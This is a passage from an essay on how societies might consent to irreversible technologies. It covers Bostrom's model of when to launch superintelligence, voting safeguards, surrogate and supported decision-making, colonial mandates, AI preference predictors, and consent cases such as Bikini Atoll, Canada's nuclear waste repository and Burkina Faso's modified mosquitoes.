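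In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, but would have 1,400 if the technology succeeded and everyone's annual risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the technology immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The *L*/(*L* + *B*) rule gives the same result. The loss is 40 years and the gain is 1,360, so the probability of success only has to exceed 40/1,400, or about 3 percent.

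The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the minimum acceptable chance of success would be 40/60, or 67 percent, and the acceptable risk would drop from 97 percent to 33 percent. With the same 20-year gain, a patient with 5 years left should accept any chance of success above 5/25, or 20 percent, while someone with 60 years left should require 60/80, or 75 percent. Bostrom recognizes that the old, the sick and the poor have reasons to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Everyone has to live with the same launch date, so people cannot each decide for themselves as a heart patient can.

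Other versions of the model allow for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In these, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast, and any wait is pointless if it achieves almost nothing. Bostrom often favours an approach the paper calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most once they have the real system to study.

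Changing the numbers in the earlier example can make acting now the better choice. Suppose the five-year delay reduces the gain by nine tenths, because most of the people the technology could have saved die in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, and going ahead is still worth 1.2. With these odds, waiting is better only if it reduces the gain by less than 8 of the 10 points. Acting now is also better if people are already nearly sure of success. With a 95 percent chance of success and the original, smaller loss from delay, going ahead is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 8.55.

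The 97 percent figure shouldn't reassure anyone much, because Bostrom counts only people alive today. An accident that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations, and including them could make the loss vastly larger. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to an online forum, Bostrom recommends not fixating on the specific numbers and says the analysis leaves out other important factors. But the general point about delay seems right. A society that refuses to decide is still making a choice, and that choice will permanently harm some people.

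### Supermajorities, repeated votes and waiting periods

Ballot papers don't ask for probabilities, so a society that wants a higher standard has to build it into its procedures.

A society could require a supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes, to make a wrong decision less likely. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out what happens when voters judge independently and each is right more often than not. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a lead of just six votes makes the majority more than 90 percent likely to be right, whether ten people voted or ten million. Almost any national majority would then meet a 90 percent standard, and a supermajority rule would be pointless. But real voters read the same news and trust the same experts, so millions of them can make the same mistake, and a two-thirds majority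 can be wrong for the same reason as a bare one.

The better argument for supermajorities is that fewer people end up living with a permanent change they voted against. But under a two-thirds rule, 34 percent of voters can defeat the other 66 percent. This gives power to people who want no change and to whoever words the question. The rule protects opponents of a technology when developers need permission to start, but it protects the developers when they have already started and the vote is on whether to stop them. A society could require two thirds to start and only a simple majority to stop, at least while stopping is still easy.

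Repeated votes protect against a passing mood or a single dishonest campaign. Sweden's parliament, for instance, normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. If each vote had a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a proposal, and the mistakes were independent, both votes would go wrong only 9 percent of the time. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because many of the voters will be the same.

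Repetition can also make approval more likely. If the proposer can keep asking after each defeat, a 30 percent chance of approval becomes an 83 percent chance of winning at least once in five attempts. Because approval is permanent, the proposer needs to win only once. A cautious society would therefore require a proposal to be approved twice and limit how soon a rejected one could return. Even then, the rule favours organizations that can afford repeated campaigns.

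Waiting periods give researchers time to learn more, and give opponents time to organize or go to court before a change becomes permanent. But delay also interferes with people. In *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (Roberts 2017), Maude wants a surgeon to amputate her healthy leg. Roberts thinks the surgeon may delay while colleagues check that she is competent. Once she has shown that she is, further delays would wrong her, because people care about when their plans succeed as well as whether they do. A public waiting period could follow the same principle, with a stated question to answer and an end date.

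Waiting suits people who can wait without much harm and companies that sell the older technology. It is hardest on people who are ill now. Bostrom also lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire. The work might move to less scrupulous developers, or a government might build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause. A short moratorium meant to keep options open might also become a permanent ban, which would remove the option of developing the technology later.

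### A standard that nobody can meet

A standard so high that no electorate could ever meet it seems to break the rule that most ordinary adults must turn out to have capacity most of the time. It also looks like an excuse for taking the decision away from them. English judges have said that the threshold for capacity is "not an unduly high one", according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*. If citizens are fit to choose a government, it is hard to see why they should have to pass a special test before choosing a technology.

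I think this objection succeeds against any standard based on citizens' abilities. If voters had to understand how an advanced AI system works before they could decide about it, nearly everyone would fail, including most members of parliament. Handing the decision to someone else wouldn't help either. A patient's relative may understand what the patient can't, but if nobody knows what a technology will do, ministers and scientists fail the test too.

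The objection is much weaker against a standard for the decision itself. Regulators may keep a capable patient from buying an unapproved drug because they find the evidence for it inadequate, without questioning her capacity. Citizens may likewise be capable of deciding about a technology but lack good enough evidence to accept it permanently. They could recognize this and adopt a two-thirds rule or a waiting period in advance, by an ordinary vote. They would also remain free to refuse the technology at any time, without passing any test.

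A standard that no possible evidence could satisfy is a disguised ban, and its supporters should defend it as a ban and admit its downsides. They can show that a standard is real by saying beforehand what result would satisfy it.

Developers can also make the standard easier to meet by changing the proposal. Suppose biologists designed a version of the mosquito gene that died out after a few generations. If this cut the possible loss from 9 to 1 and left the gain unchanged, the standard would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and voters might reasonably be confident enough to approve it. If no such version existed and the evidence for the permanent one remained poor, they could reject it for now and reconsider when researchers knew more.

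## Deciding for people who cannot decide for themselves

When a patient can't make a decision, doctors often can't put it off. The woman with gangrene may die if nobody decides about her feet, so a surrogate decides for her. If a society lacked the capacity to decide about an irreversible technology, and people would die if the decision were delayed, someone might propose a surrogate for the society too. Whether this makes sense depends on what surrogates in medicine are supposed to do, and on who may become one.

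### The order of standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an orthodox view in which a surrogate applies three standards in order, moving to the next only when the one before it does not settle the decision.

1. Advance instructions: the surrogate follows instructions that the patient left while she still had capacity, such as a written refusal of life support.
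2. Substituted judgment: the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen, going by her values and past decisions.
3. Best interests: the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient, taking her wishes into account.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, give two reasons for ranking a patient's instructions above a surrogate's reconstruction of the patient's wishes. Instructions are better evidence of what the patient wanted, and giving them is itself a decision, so Buchanan and Brock called them "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs a refusal of ventilation has refused it, whereas her sister can only believe that she would have. Substituted judgment therefore falls short of consent even when the surrogate guesses right.

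Many patients leave no instructions, and those who do often write something too vague to use. Instructions can also conflict with what the patient now enjoys. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect writes that doctors shouldn't prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, likes gardening and music, and no longer cares about her intellect. Ronald Dworkin would have followed her earlier wishes, provided she had lost the ability to act on any convictions. Jaworska would give priority to whatever she still values.

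Substituted judgment works only for patients who once had capacity. An infant has made no earlier decisions that would help a surrogate work out what the infant would choose, so the surrogate has to decide according to the infant's best interests. A best-interests decision can still take account of what the patient cares about. A girl who can't follow an explanation of two treatments may love dancing, and her surrogate can ask which treatment would let her keep dancing.

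### How well surrogates predict

Surrogates are only moderately good at substituted judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked the patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

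Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71 percent, although one of the studies it covers found that discussion helped. In *I Wish I Knew* (2025), Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues studied 667 people over 50 in Switzerland. They were right about their partners' wishes between 35 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the question. More than 80 percent thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well.

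Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), a study of imagined strokes that shares the earlier review's title, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 percent of the time, but 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been more accurate. Surrogates did no better than chance at predicting whether the patient would join a certain kind of drug trial.

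Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared how accurately surrogates and a crude rule predicted patients' wishes. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Several studies also found that doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did.

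Patients may also want their families to decide for them, and deciding may comfort the families. But these reasons for letting families decide depend on a personal relationship that a government doesn't have with millions of citizens.

### Applying the standards to a society

A constitution is the nearest thing most societies have to advance instructions. It bars later governments from doing certain things, however popular. But the people who wrote the older constitutions are dead and had never heard of self-spreading genes, and a general promise of liberty or welfare gives little guidance about them. Most citizens also live under instructions that someone else wrote, unlike the woman with dementia, who wrote her own. Living citizens could do better by agreeing now, before any developer starts campaigning, on what must happen before an irreversible release.

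A more basic problem with substituted judgment is that a society facing a completely new technology is less like someone who has lost the capacity to decide than like someone who never had it for this decision. A surrogate could still infer the society's values from its past choices, and might conclude that a country which banned genetically modified crops would refuse a self-spreading gene. Another surrogate might conclude that the same country would accept the gene because it spends heavily on fighting malaria. Both could be citing good evidence, since majority views on different questions can contradict one another, and there may be no fact about what the society would have chosen.

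The best-interests standard can apply to anyone, but medicine applies it to one patient at a time. The woman with gangrene would lose her feet but keep her life, so she would bear the loss and also receive the benefit. A technology may ruin some people and enrich others, and the medical standard has no rule for weighing one person's interests against another's. It is most useful where people with nearly any idea of a good life would agree, as with not dying of malaria. For anything more contested, an official would also need a theory of justice, and citizens disagree about those too.

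### Who the surrogate would be

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) sets safeguards for measures that affect a person's power to make legal decisions. The measures have to respect the person's rights, will and preferences, avoid conflicts of interest, last for the shortest possible time, and face regular review by an independent body. Guardianship law in many countries has similar conditions, and someone with recognized authority normally has to appoint the guardian. Three candidates for a society's surrogate compare like this:

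| | Parliament | Expert agency | Company developing the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By voters | By ministers or parliament | By shareholders |
| Loyalty | To voters, but also to a party | To its legal purpose | Mainly to shareholders |
| Conflict of interest | Donors and tax revenue | Careers in the same field | Profits if the answer is yes |
| Review | Elections and courts | Parliament and courts | Regulators, if any have the power |
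| End date | The next election | Often a fixed term | None |

The company is the worst candidate for guardian. Its managers may sincerely want to help the public, but no court would let a clinic act as a patient's guardian in deciding whether to buy the clinic's own operation.

Experts understand the technology best, but the comparison between doctors and relatives suggests that knowing a subject doesn't tell you what other people want. Parliament has the best claim to decide because voters choose its members and can dismiss them, but it may not be good at predicting what voters want. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American state politicians thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they actually were.

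Members of parliament also belong to the society whose capacity is in doubt. If nobody knows what a technology will do, they are as ignorant as everyone else. If scientists do know, they can tell the public as well as parliament.

A parliament may still have the authority to decide, but that authority doesn't come from judging its voters incapable. It represents them roughly as a lawyer represents a client, who can dismiss the lawyer at any time, whereas a guardian can overrule the person they act for. A minister who says the government must choose for people because they can't understand a technology has moved from representing them to acting as their guardian.

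An end date on a surrogate's power is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the surrogate's irreversible decisions will outlast it. In medicine, surrogates can authorize amputations because waiting could kill the patient. The rules are stricter for permanent procedures with no medical need. In England and Wales, for example, under the Mental Capacity Act's code of practice, proposals for non-therapeutic sterilization go to a court. By the same reasoning, a society's surrogate might take urgent steps to keep people alive, but would need a very strong reason to make a permanent change that could wait.

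### Peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves"

Governments have declared whole societies incapable of deciding for themselves before. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended a wide freedom from interference, but excluded children and "backward" societies "in which the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", or legal childhood. Mill thought a despot could rightly rule such people if he aimed to improve them and succeeded.

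Chiu and Taylor (2011), in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, emphasize that Mill wanted this rule to end itself. He held that people were entitled to full liberty once they could improve through free and equal discussion. Until then, the ruler was to lead them through stages. They would learn obedience and steady work, then live under general laws instead of personal commands, and later send representatives to advise the ruler, which would give them practice for governing themselves.

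A despot has no obvious reason to work towards losing power. Mill suggested that rivalry between rulers might push them to do so, but he relied largely on the character of good administrators. He had worked for decades at the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, and claimed that such a body had "no duty to perform except to the governed". The East India Company is therefore a precedent for a company acting as a society's surrogate.

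By Mill's own account, British officials in Bengal mistook a class of hereditary rent collectors for landowners and gave them the powers of landlords. The new landlords did nothing to improve their estates and lived off the peasants. Mill blamed the officials' inability to imagine a society unlike their own, and admitted elsewhere that foreigners "do not feel with the people". Chiu and Taylor are surprised that Mill still trusted colonial officials, because he saw clearly how unchecked power corrupted husbands, who often at least loved their wives.

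After the First World War the victors wrote guardianship into international law. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant covered territories taken from the defeated powers, whose peoples were supposedly "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. Their well-being was "a sacred trust of civilization", and "advanced nations" would exercise "tutelage" over them under mandates. There were three classes of mandate:

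- Some communities of the former Ottoman Empire received provisional recognition as nations, with a foreign power to advise and assist them. Their wishes had to be "a principal consideration" in choosing that power.
- In Central Africa, the foreign power governed directly, subject to rules against abuses such as the slave trade.
- In South West Africa and some Pacific islands, it could govern the territory as part of its own.

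Formally, this system met some of the conditions for a surrogate. The foreign powers reported every year, and a permanent commission examined the reports. But the powers wrote the reports themselves, and the commission could only advise the League's Council. Only the Ottoman class was promised an end to the arrangement. Assistance there would last until the communities could "stand alone", but Article 22 set no test for that. Iraq became independent in 1932, which the League of Nations' *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) recalled with satisfaction. South West Africa, now Namibia, remained under South African control until 1990.

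By 1960 many former colonies had joined the United Nations. That year the General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (Resolution 1514) by 89 votes to none, with nine countries abstaining, including Britain, France and the United States. The declaration barred governments from ever using a people's lack of political experience, wealth or schooling as a "pretext" for delaying independence. It also required them to take immediate steps to transfer power without conditions.

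Under the resolution, even if a colony was unprepared for independence, that gave no one else a right to rule it. The word "pretext" also points to a conflict of interest, since the governments that judged whether a people was ready lost territory if the answer was yes. Their judgments covered entire peoples and nearly all public decisions, whereas a modern clinician has to presume capacity and assess it for one decision at a time. Anyone who now declares a public incapable of deciding about a technology should expect people to ask who profits from the finding and what evidence would reverse it.

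The analogy with irreversible technology is limited, because independence gives later generations more power to decide, although the resolution's preamble calls liberation "irreversible". People who regret releasing a self-spreading gene can't recall it the way a new state can repeal its bad laws.

Colonial powers also used incapacity as a reason to act without permission. But someone who doubts that the public can consent to a technology is usually arguing for leaving the public alone, so a developer can't use Resolution 1514 to rebut that argument. Rich countries would repeat the colonial pattern if they stopped a country with malaria from releasing the gene because its people supposedly couldn't understand it. They could still object that the gene might cross into their own territory, since that objection doesn't depend on anyone's incapacity.

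### Support instead of substitution

Disability law has moved in a similar direction. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for a shift from substitute to supported decision-making in *General comment No. 1* (2014), its interpretation of Article 12. A man with a learning disability who wants to rent a flat might choose a friend to explain the lease in simple words, talk through the costs and come to the meeting with the landlord. He still decides whether to sign. If nobody can find out what a person wants, the Committee asks for the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences rather than a judgment about their best interests.

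Critics reply that someone still has to decide for a patient in a coma, and that interpreting the patient's will looks a lot like substituted judgment. When they ratified the Convention, Canada and Australia declared that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. A supporter can also steer the person they are helping, perhaps without meaning to.

The objection about comas has little force for a society, because most of its adults are conscious and can say what they think. If they don't understand a proposal, others can give them plain explanations in their own languages, time to read them, and money to hire experts who don't work for the developer. The worry about steering is more serious, because a developer that pays for a public education campaign has a stake in what the public decides. Support also can't provide facts that nobody has discovered, but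 a surrogate would lack those facts too.

### Children and future people

Support cannot enable infants or people who will be born in 2150 to make their own decisions. Someone has to consider their interests for them, whatever one thinks of surrogates for adults.

Many children can take part to some extent. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides children into those who have capacity for a decision, those with some ability, and those with little or none. Adults should listen to the wishes of children in the middle group but may sometimes overrule them. Hannah Jones, a British girl whose case reached the newspapers in 2008, refused a heart transplant but later changed her mind, and at 18 said she was glad she had. Teenagers would live with a transformed society for longer than most voters, so there is a good case for asking them about it. Austria has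 let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007.

Adults have to decide for younger children based on the children's best interests. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. Parents may therefore approve a heart operation that can't wait, but should postpone permanent changes that can wait. The same principle favours technologies that the next generation could still reject. It doesn't favour every delay, because children could die of malaria while a technology that would prevent it is postponed.

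People who don't exist yet are harder to represent than a toddler, because a surrogate can see what a toddler likes but can't observe the preferences of people in 2150. The decision may also affect which people exist. If a technology changes where people work and whom they meet, they will have different children. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that this makes it hard to say whom a bad policy harms, since the people living with its results would otherwise never have existed. Many philosophers still think it is wrong to leave them a miserable world. A surrogate would then be looking after whoever turns out to exist, and no future person could correct or dismiss the surrogate for doing it badly.

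### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Wales has had an official with a job like this since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years, to guard future generations' ability to meet their needs. Sophie Howe was the first, and Derek Walker took over in 2023. The Act also requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to set and pursue objectives for long-term well-being.

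The Commissioner can advise public bodies, do research, and review how well a body takes account of the long term. If the Commissioner makes a recommendation after a review, the body must take all reasonable steps to follow it unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to meet its objectives. It must publish its response. The Commissioner also publishes a major report before each Welsh parliamentary election.

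The best-known dispute was over a proposed motorway around Newport. Howe argued publicly that it would serve future generations badly, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it because of its cost and environmental effects. Howe's influence on the decision is hard to judge because many others also opposed the road.

The Commissioner can't veto a decision or fine anyone, and has no authority over private companies or most of what the UK government does. Citizens can't easily enforce the Act either. In 2019 a High Court judge refused permission for a legal challenge that relied on the Act to oppose a school closure, and described the Act's duties as deliberately vague and aspirational.

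The office's fixed term and legal purpose fit the conditions for a surrogate well, but its appointment process fits them less well, because the ministers who choose the Commissioner are among those the Commissioner monitors. A stronger office might not last. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could demand time to prepare an opinion on a bill, potentially delaying it. Parliament appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006.

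The Commissioner is in effect an advocate for future people, and nobody in Wales treats the Commissioner's approval as their consent. Advocacy may be the most that an institution can honestly offer them. An advocate could make a government answer for an irreversible decision before taking it, but the advocate's approval wouldn't justify a claim that people in 2150 had agreed.

### Predicting what people would choose

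AI might make substituted judgment more accurate. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor", which would estimate what a patient wants from surveys of similar people. Brian Earp and colleagues later proposed personalizing the predictor by training a language model on a patient's emails, social media posts and medical records, and asking it which treatment the patient would choose.

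The argument for such tools begins with the poor record of human surrogates. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) adds that there is often no medically best option, so the choice depends on the patient's values. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of these tools, but surrogates wanted to keep the final decision, and some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care.

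Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a dilemma for the personalized version. If a patient's messages contain good evidence of what she wanted, her family can read them. If they don't, the model can produce a plausible answer, but that answer will at best reflect what people like her want. Predictions are also hard to check. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) points out that illness can radically change what patients want, so their earlier answers to hypothetical questions can't settle what they would want now.

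Researchers have built similar tools for groups. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe systems in which a language model drafts statements about a policy, predicts how each participant would rate them, and helps pick one with broad support. Other researchers have proposed simulating whole citizens' assemblies. Revel and Pénigaud think these tools can help people discover common ground, but should never produce binding decisions. They argue that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that it does not exist apart from the procedures people use to represent it. If the public has no settled view on a new technology, there is no fact that would make a prediction of that view right or wrong.

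Marchegiani's dilemma also applies to groups. A government can consult polls when citizens have clear views about a technology, but when the technology is so new that they have none, the model has to extrapolate from their views on other things.

Even a perfect prediction that people would agree is only a more precise form of hypothetical consent, and it doesn't give anyone permission to act. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer interviews a single voter and uses the answers to decide who should run the country. Even if it always chose the candidate whom most people would have elected, nobody else would have voted. Similarly, a shop that correctly predicts you would buy a coat can't just charge your card and send it. Buchanan and Brock make the same point about patients, whose informed consent is "an act of will, not the mere expression of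 a preference".

With an unconscious patient, a prediction may be the best anyone can do. That reasoning may not extend to future people. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that even a child's predicted future preferences can't support substituted judgment the way an adult's past preferences can, and can at most inform a judgment about best interests. Some of these preferences would also be self-reinforcing, since a child who has a treatment may grow up glad of it. A forecast that people in 2150 will approve of a technology has the same weakness if they would approve only because they grew up with it.

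Predictions could still be useful before a decision. If planners forecast that a fishing community will object to a dam, they know whom to visit first, and if they forecast that most people would refuse a proposal, they have a good reason to drop it early. Funer and Hempeler mention that building an accurate predictor for patients may take more effort than helping patients write instructions while they still can. Asking adults who are able to answer is usually easier still.

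## Communities that have been asked to consent

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes asked a whole community for permission before doing something that would be hard to undo. The US Navy asked the people of an atoll to leave so that it could test atomic bombs there. A Canadian organization asked towns and First Nations whether they would store nuclear waste, and malaria researchers asked West African villages to accept genetically modified mosquitoes. In the most ambitious case, a committee wanted society at large to agree before anyone edited the genes of future children. International law describes in fair detail how to seek consent from Indigenous peoples.

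### Free, prior and informed consent

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. It isn't legally binding, but many governments have committed to it. For certain decisions, it requires an Indigenous people's free, prior and informed consent, meaning permission given without pressure, before the decision, and with adequate information.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), explains what each word requires. Consent is free if nobody threatens or manipulates the people, and they choose their own representatives and help decide how the consultation will run. It is prior if the consultation starts while the project is still being planned and leaves them time to decide in their own way. It is informed if they get accurate information in a language they understand, including how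 reversible the project would be. Their institutions should also get resources to deal with technical questions. The people may propose a different project, which largely answers Hansson's complaint that companies consult the public only after choosing everything themselves.

The people have to agree explicitly to each phase of a project, not just to the project in general, and the parties should set times for reviewing and renewing the agreement.

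Because the right to consent is collective, the UN Expert Mechanism wants community members to settle disagreements under their own laws and customs. The rule therefore does more to protect a community from outsiders than to protect dissenters within it.

### Whether a people has a veto

Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration in 2007, partly because they feared that it would let Indigenous peoples veto government decisions. All four later endorsed it. The wording, which Department of Justice Canada's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2020) reprints, varies with what a government wants to do:

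| Article | Plan | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Move a people off its land | No relocation without consent |
| 29 | Store hazardous materials there | Effective measures to ensure that none takes place without consent |
| 32 | Approve a mine or other project there | Consultation in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |
| 19 | Pass a law that may affect the people | Consultation in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |
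| 30 | Use the land for military activities | A relevant public interest, or the people's agreement or request |

A people can evidently refuse to move. But if a government consults them in good faith about a mine and they still say no, article 32 doesn't settle whether the mine may go ahead.

The UN Expert Mechanism describes a "sliding scale" under which consent is necessary whenever a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land. Higher stakes give a community more power to refuse, without having to pass any test, whereas under the risk-sensitive threshold in medicine they can make it harder for a patient's refusal to count.

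The Expert Mechanism thinks that arguing about vetoes undermines the idea of consent. It says a government that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and must prove that overriding the refusal is strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or to meet a compelling public need, which does not include making money.

That gives the people a strong presumption in their favour but not quite a veto. It wouldn't be enough in medicine, where it would let a surgeon amputate without the patient's consent whenever a court found the public benefit compelling. But a community that refuses a project may also be deciding for outsiders who need it, which is a reason to let governments occasionally override a refusal.

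Canadian courts have been more cautious still. The Kebaowek First Nation objected to a nuclear waste landfill at Chalk River, Ontario, on what it says is its traditional territory. In 2025 the Federal Court quashed the regulator's approval but held that consent is a "right to a robust process", not a veto (Fasken, *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto*, 2025). The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in October 2026 (Mach, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*, 2026). It found that Canada's 2021 statute on the Declaration only provides a framework for implementing it, so the Declaration doesn't automatically override existing law. The Nation has since turned to the Supreme Court (First Peoples Law weekly digest, 2026).

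A government can also promise a community the power to refuse. On 15 July 2026, British Columbia signed an agreement with Simpcw First Nation that requires Simpcw's consent for the Yellowhead copper mine, according to Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026).

### Bikini Atoll

American forces captured the Marshall Islands from Japan in the Second World War. In January 1946 the US Navy chose one of the atolls, Bikini, to test atomic bombs on warships. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, Bikini was isolated and had a deep harbour, and its population of 166 looked easy to move.

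The Navy had already chosen the site when Commodore Ben Wyatt, the military governor, flew in on Sunday 10 February to ask for it. He spoke to the islanders after church. According to *A Short History of the People of Bikini Atoll*, he asked whether they would leave temporarily so that the United States could test bombs for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". He compared them, according to Navy records, to the Children of Israel, whom God led to the Promised Land. He also described the power of the bomb, but the islanders had little contact with the outside world and no way to check or question what he told them.

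Their leader, Juda, agreed on their behalf. It is hard to see how he could have refused a military governor whose country had just won a war. *Evacuation of Bikini*, an account of the resettlement, attributes the agreement to "historical conditioning to obedience", especially after more than 25 years of autocratic Japanese rule. The Navy let the islanders choose only which of three other atolls to move to. On the day they left, cameramen filmed a re-enactment of Wyatt's visit and had the islanders repeat their farewell ceremony to their ancestors. The Navy evidently wanted to be able to show that the islanders had agreed.

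The islanders chose Rongerik, which was a quarter the size of Bikini, and the Navy left them there with two weeks' food. Juda soon pleaded with Wyatt to let them go home. Time's *Atomic Age Look Homeward Angel* reported that the explosions hadn't knocked down any palm trees on Bikini, but the water around it was still dangerously radioactive.

The United States carried out 21 more tests there by 1958, some of them with hydrogen bombs far more powerful than anything Wyatt could have described. Some families moved back around 1970 but had to leave again in 1978, after doctors found radioactive caesium building up in their bodies. Consent covers only the act as described, so even a freely given agreement to leave temporarily would not have covered these later tests or their effects.

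Article 10 of the Declaration would now forbid such a removal without consent. Article 30 is much weaker because it allows a government to use Indigenous land for military purposes if a relevant public interest justifies it. A commodore who believed that the tests would end all world wars could have claimed such an interest.

### Canada's nuclear waste repository

Canada has been looking for somewhere to bury its used nuclear fuel, which will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the country's nuclear power companies fund, looked for communities to volunteer. The small northern Ontario town of Ignace was the first in its area to respond. It asked in 2010 to learn more, according to NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area*. Twenty-two communities entered the search, and NWMO's rules allowed each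 to leave at any time before it signed a final agreement.

Ignace's neighbour, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, discussed the project with NWMO for more than a decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process*. Communities could also hire their own experts, which is much better than relying on the developer's engineers, although NWMO, the developer, provided the money.

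By 2024 two areas remained, and NWMO wanted both the municipality and the local First Nation to agree before it chose an area, according to Global News. In the Ignace area, the town council voted in favour in July after a poll of residents, and Wabigoon Lake's members voted yes in November. In the other area, the municipality of South Bruce held a referendum in October in which 51.2 percent voted yes, a margin of 78 votes, but the neighbouring Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still considering the project. NWMO chose the Ignace area on 28 November, as it announced in *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada’s deep geological repository* (2024).

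Ignace and South Bruce had signed agreements that would pay the chosen host more than C$100 million over many decades. A struggling town may find it hard to turn down that much money, but on the usual definition an attractive offer isn't coercion. South Bruce's narrow result also suggests many residents felt free to vote no.

It is less clear what Wabigoon Lake agreed to. NWMO writes that its members "confirmed their willingness to host the project". Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024) quotes the Nation's own statement that the vote "does not signify approval of the project". Members had agreed only to enter the next phase, a detailed environmental and technical study under a process that upholds the Nation's own laws. This is a little like Vincent agreeing to a needle when he and the doctor had different needles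 in mind, except that Vincent's misunderstanding stayed hidden. Because the Nation published its reading straight away, NWMO can't reasonably treat the vote as final permission.

Wabigoon Lake still has time to refuse. Building the repository would take about 20 years, and only then would the first of some six million bundles of fuel go more than 500 metres underground. This makes the permanent step easier to foresee than with most technologies. Future engineers could probably dig the bundles up, at great expense.

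In June 2026, ministers put the repository forward for support under the Building Canada Act (World Nuclear News, *Canadian repository put forward for federal support*, 2026). An official notice followed in September. If the federal government declares the $26 billion project to be in the national interest, it could streamline the federal approvals (Law, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project*, 2026).

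As of 5 November the government was taking comments until 15 January, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Full vetting on waste plan urged*. Opponents want the full assessment many people had expected, with public hearings that also cover transport. The government says it would protect the environment and uphold Indigenous rights. But a lighter federal review would leave members of Wabigoon Lake, which voted to enter a phase of careful study, with less independent evidence for their next decision.

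Trucks or trains would carry the fuel across northern Ontario, and many First Nations and municipalities in the region object. NWMO replies that no transport accident involving nuclear waste has ever happened in Canada. It did not require these communities' agreement when choosing the site, so even this careful process faced the problem of who belongs to the group whose consent is needed.

### Modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

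Target Malaria, a research project with money from the Gates Foundation, hopes one day to fight malaria with a gene drive, the kind of self-spreading gene described earlier. As one step toward this, in August 2025 it released genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso that produce almost only male offspring. Males don't bite, and because these mosquitoes don't carry a gene drive, the modification should die out by itself.

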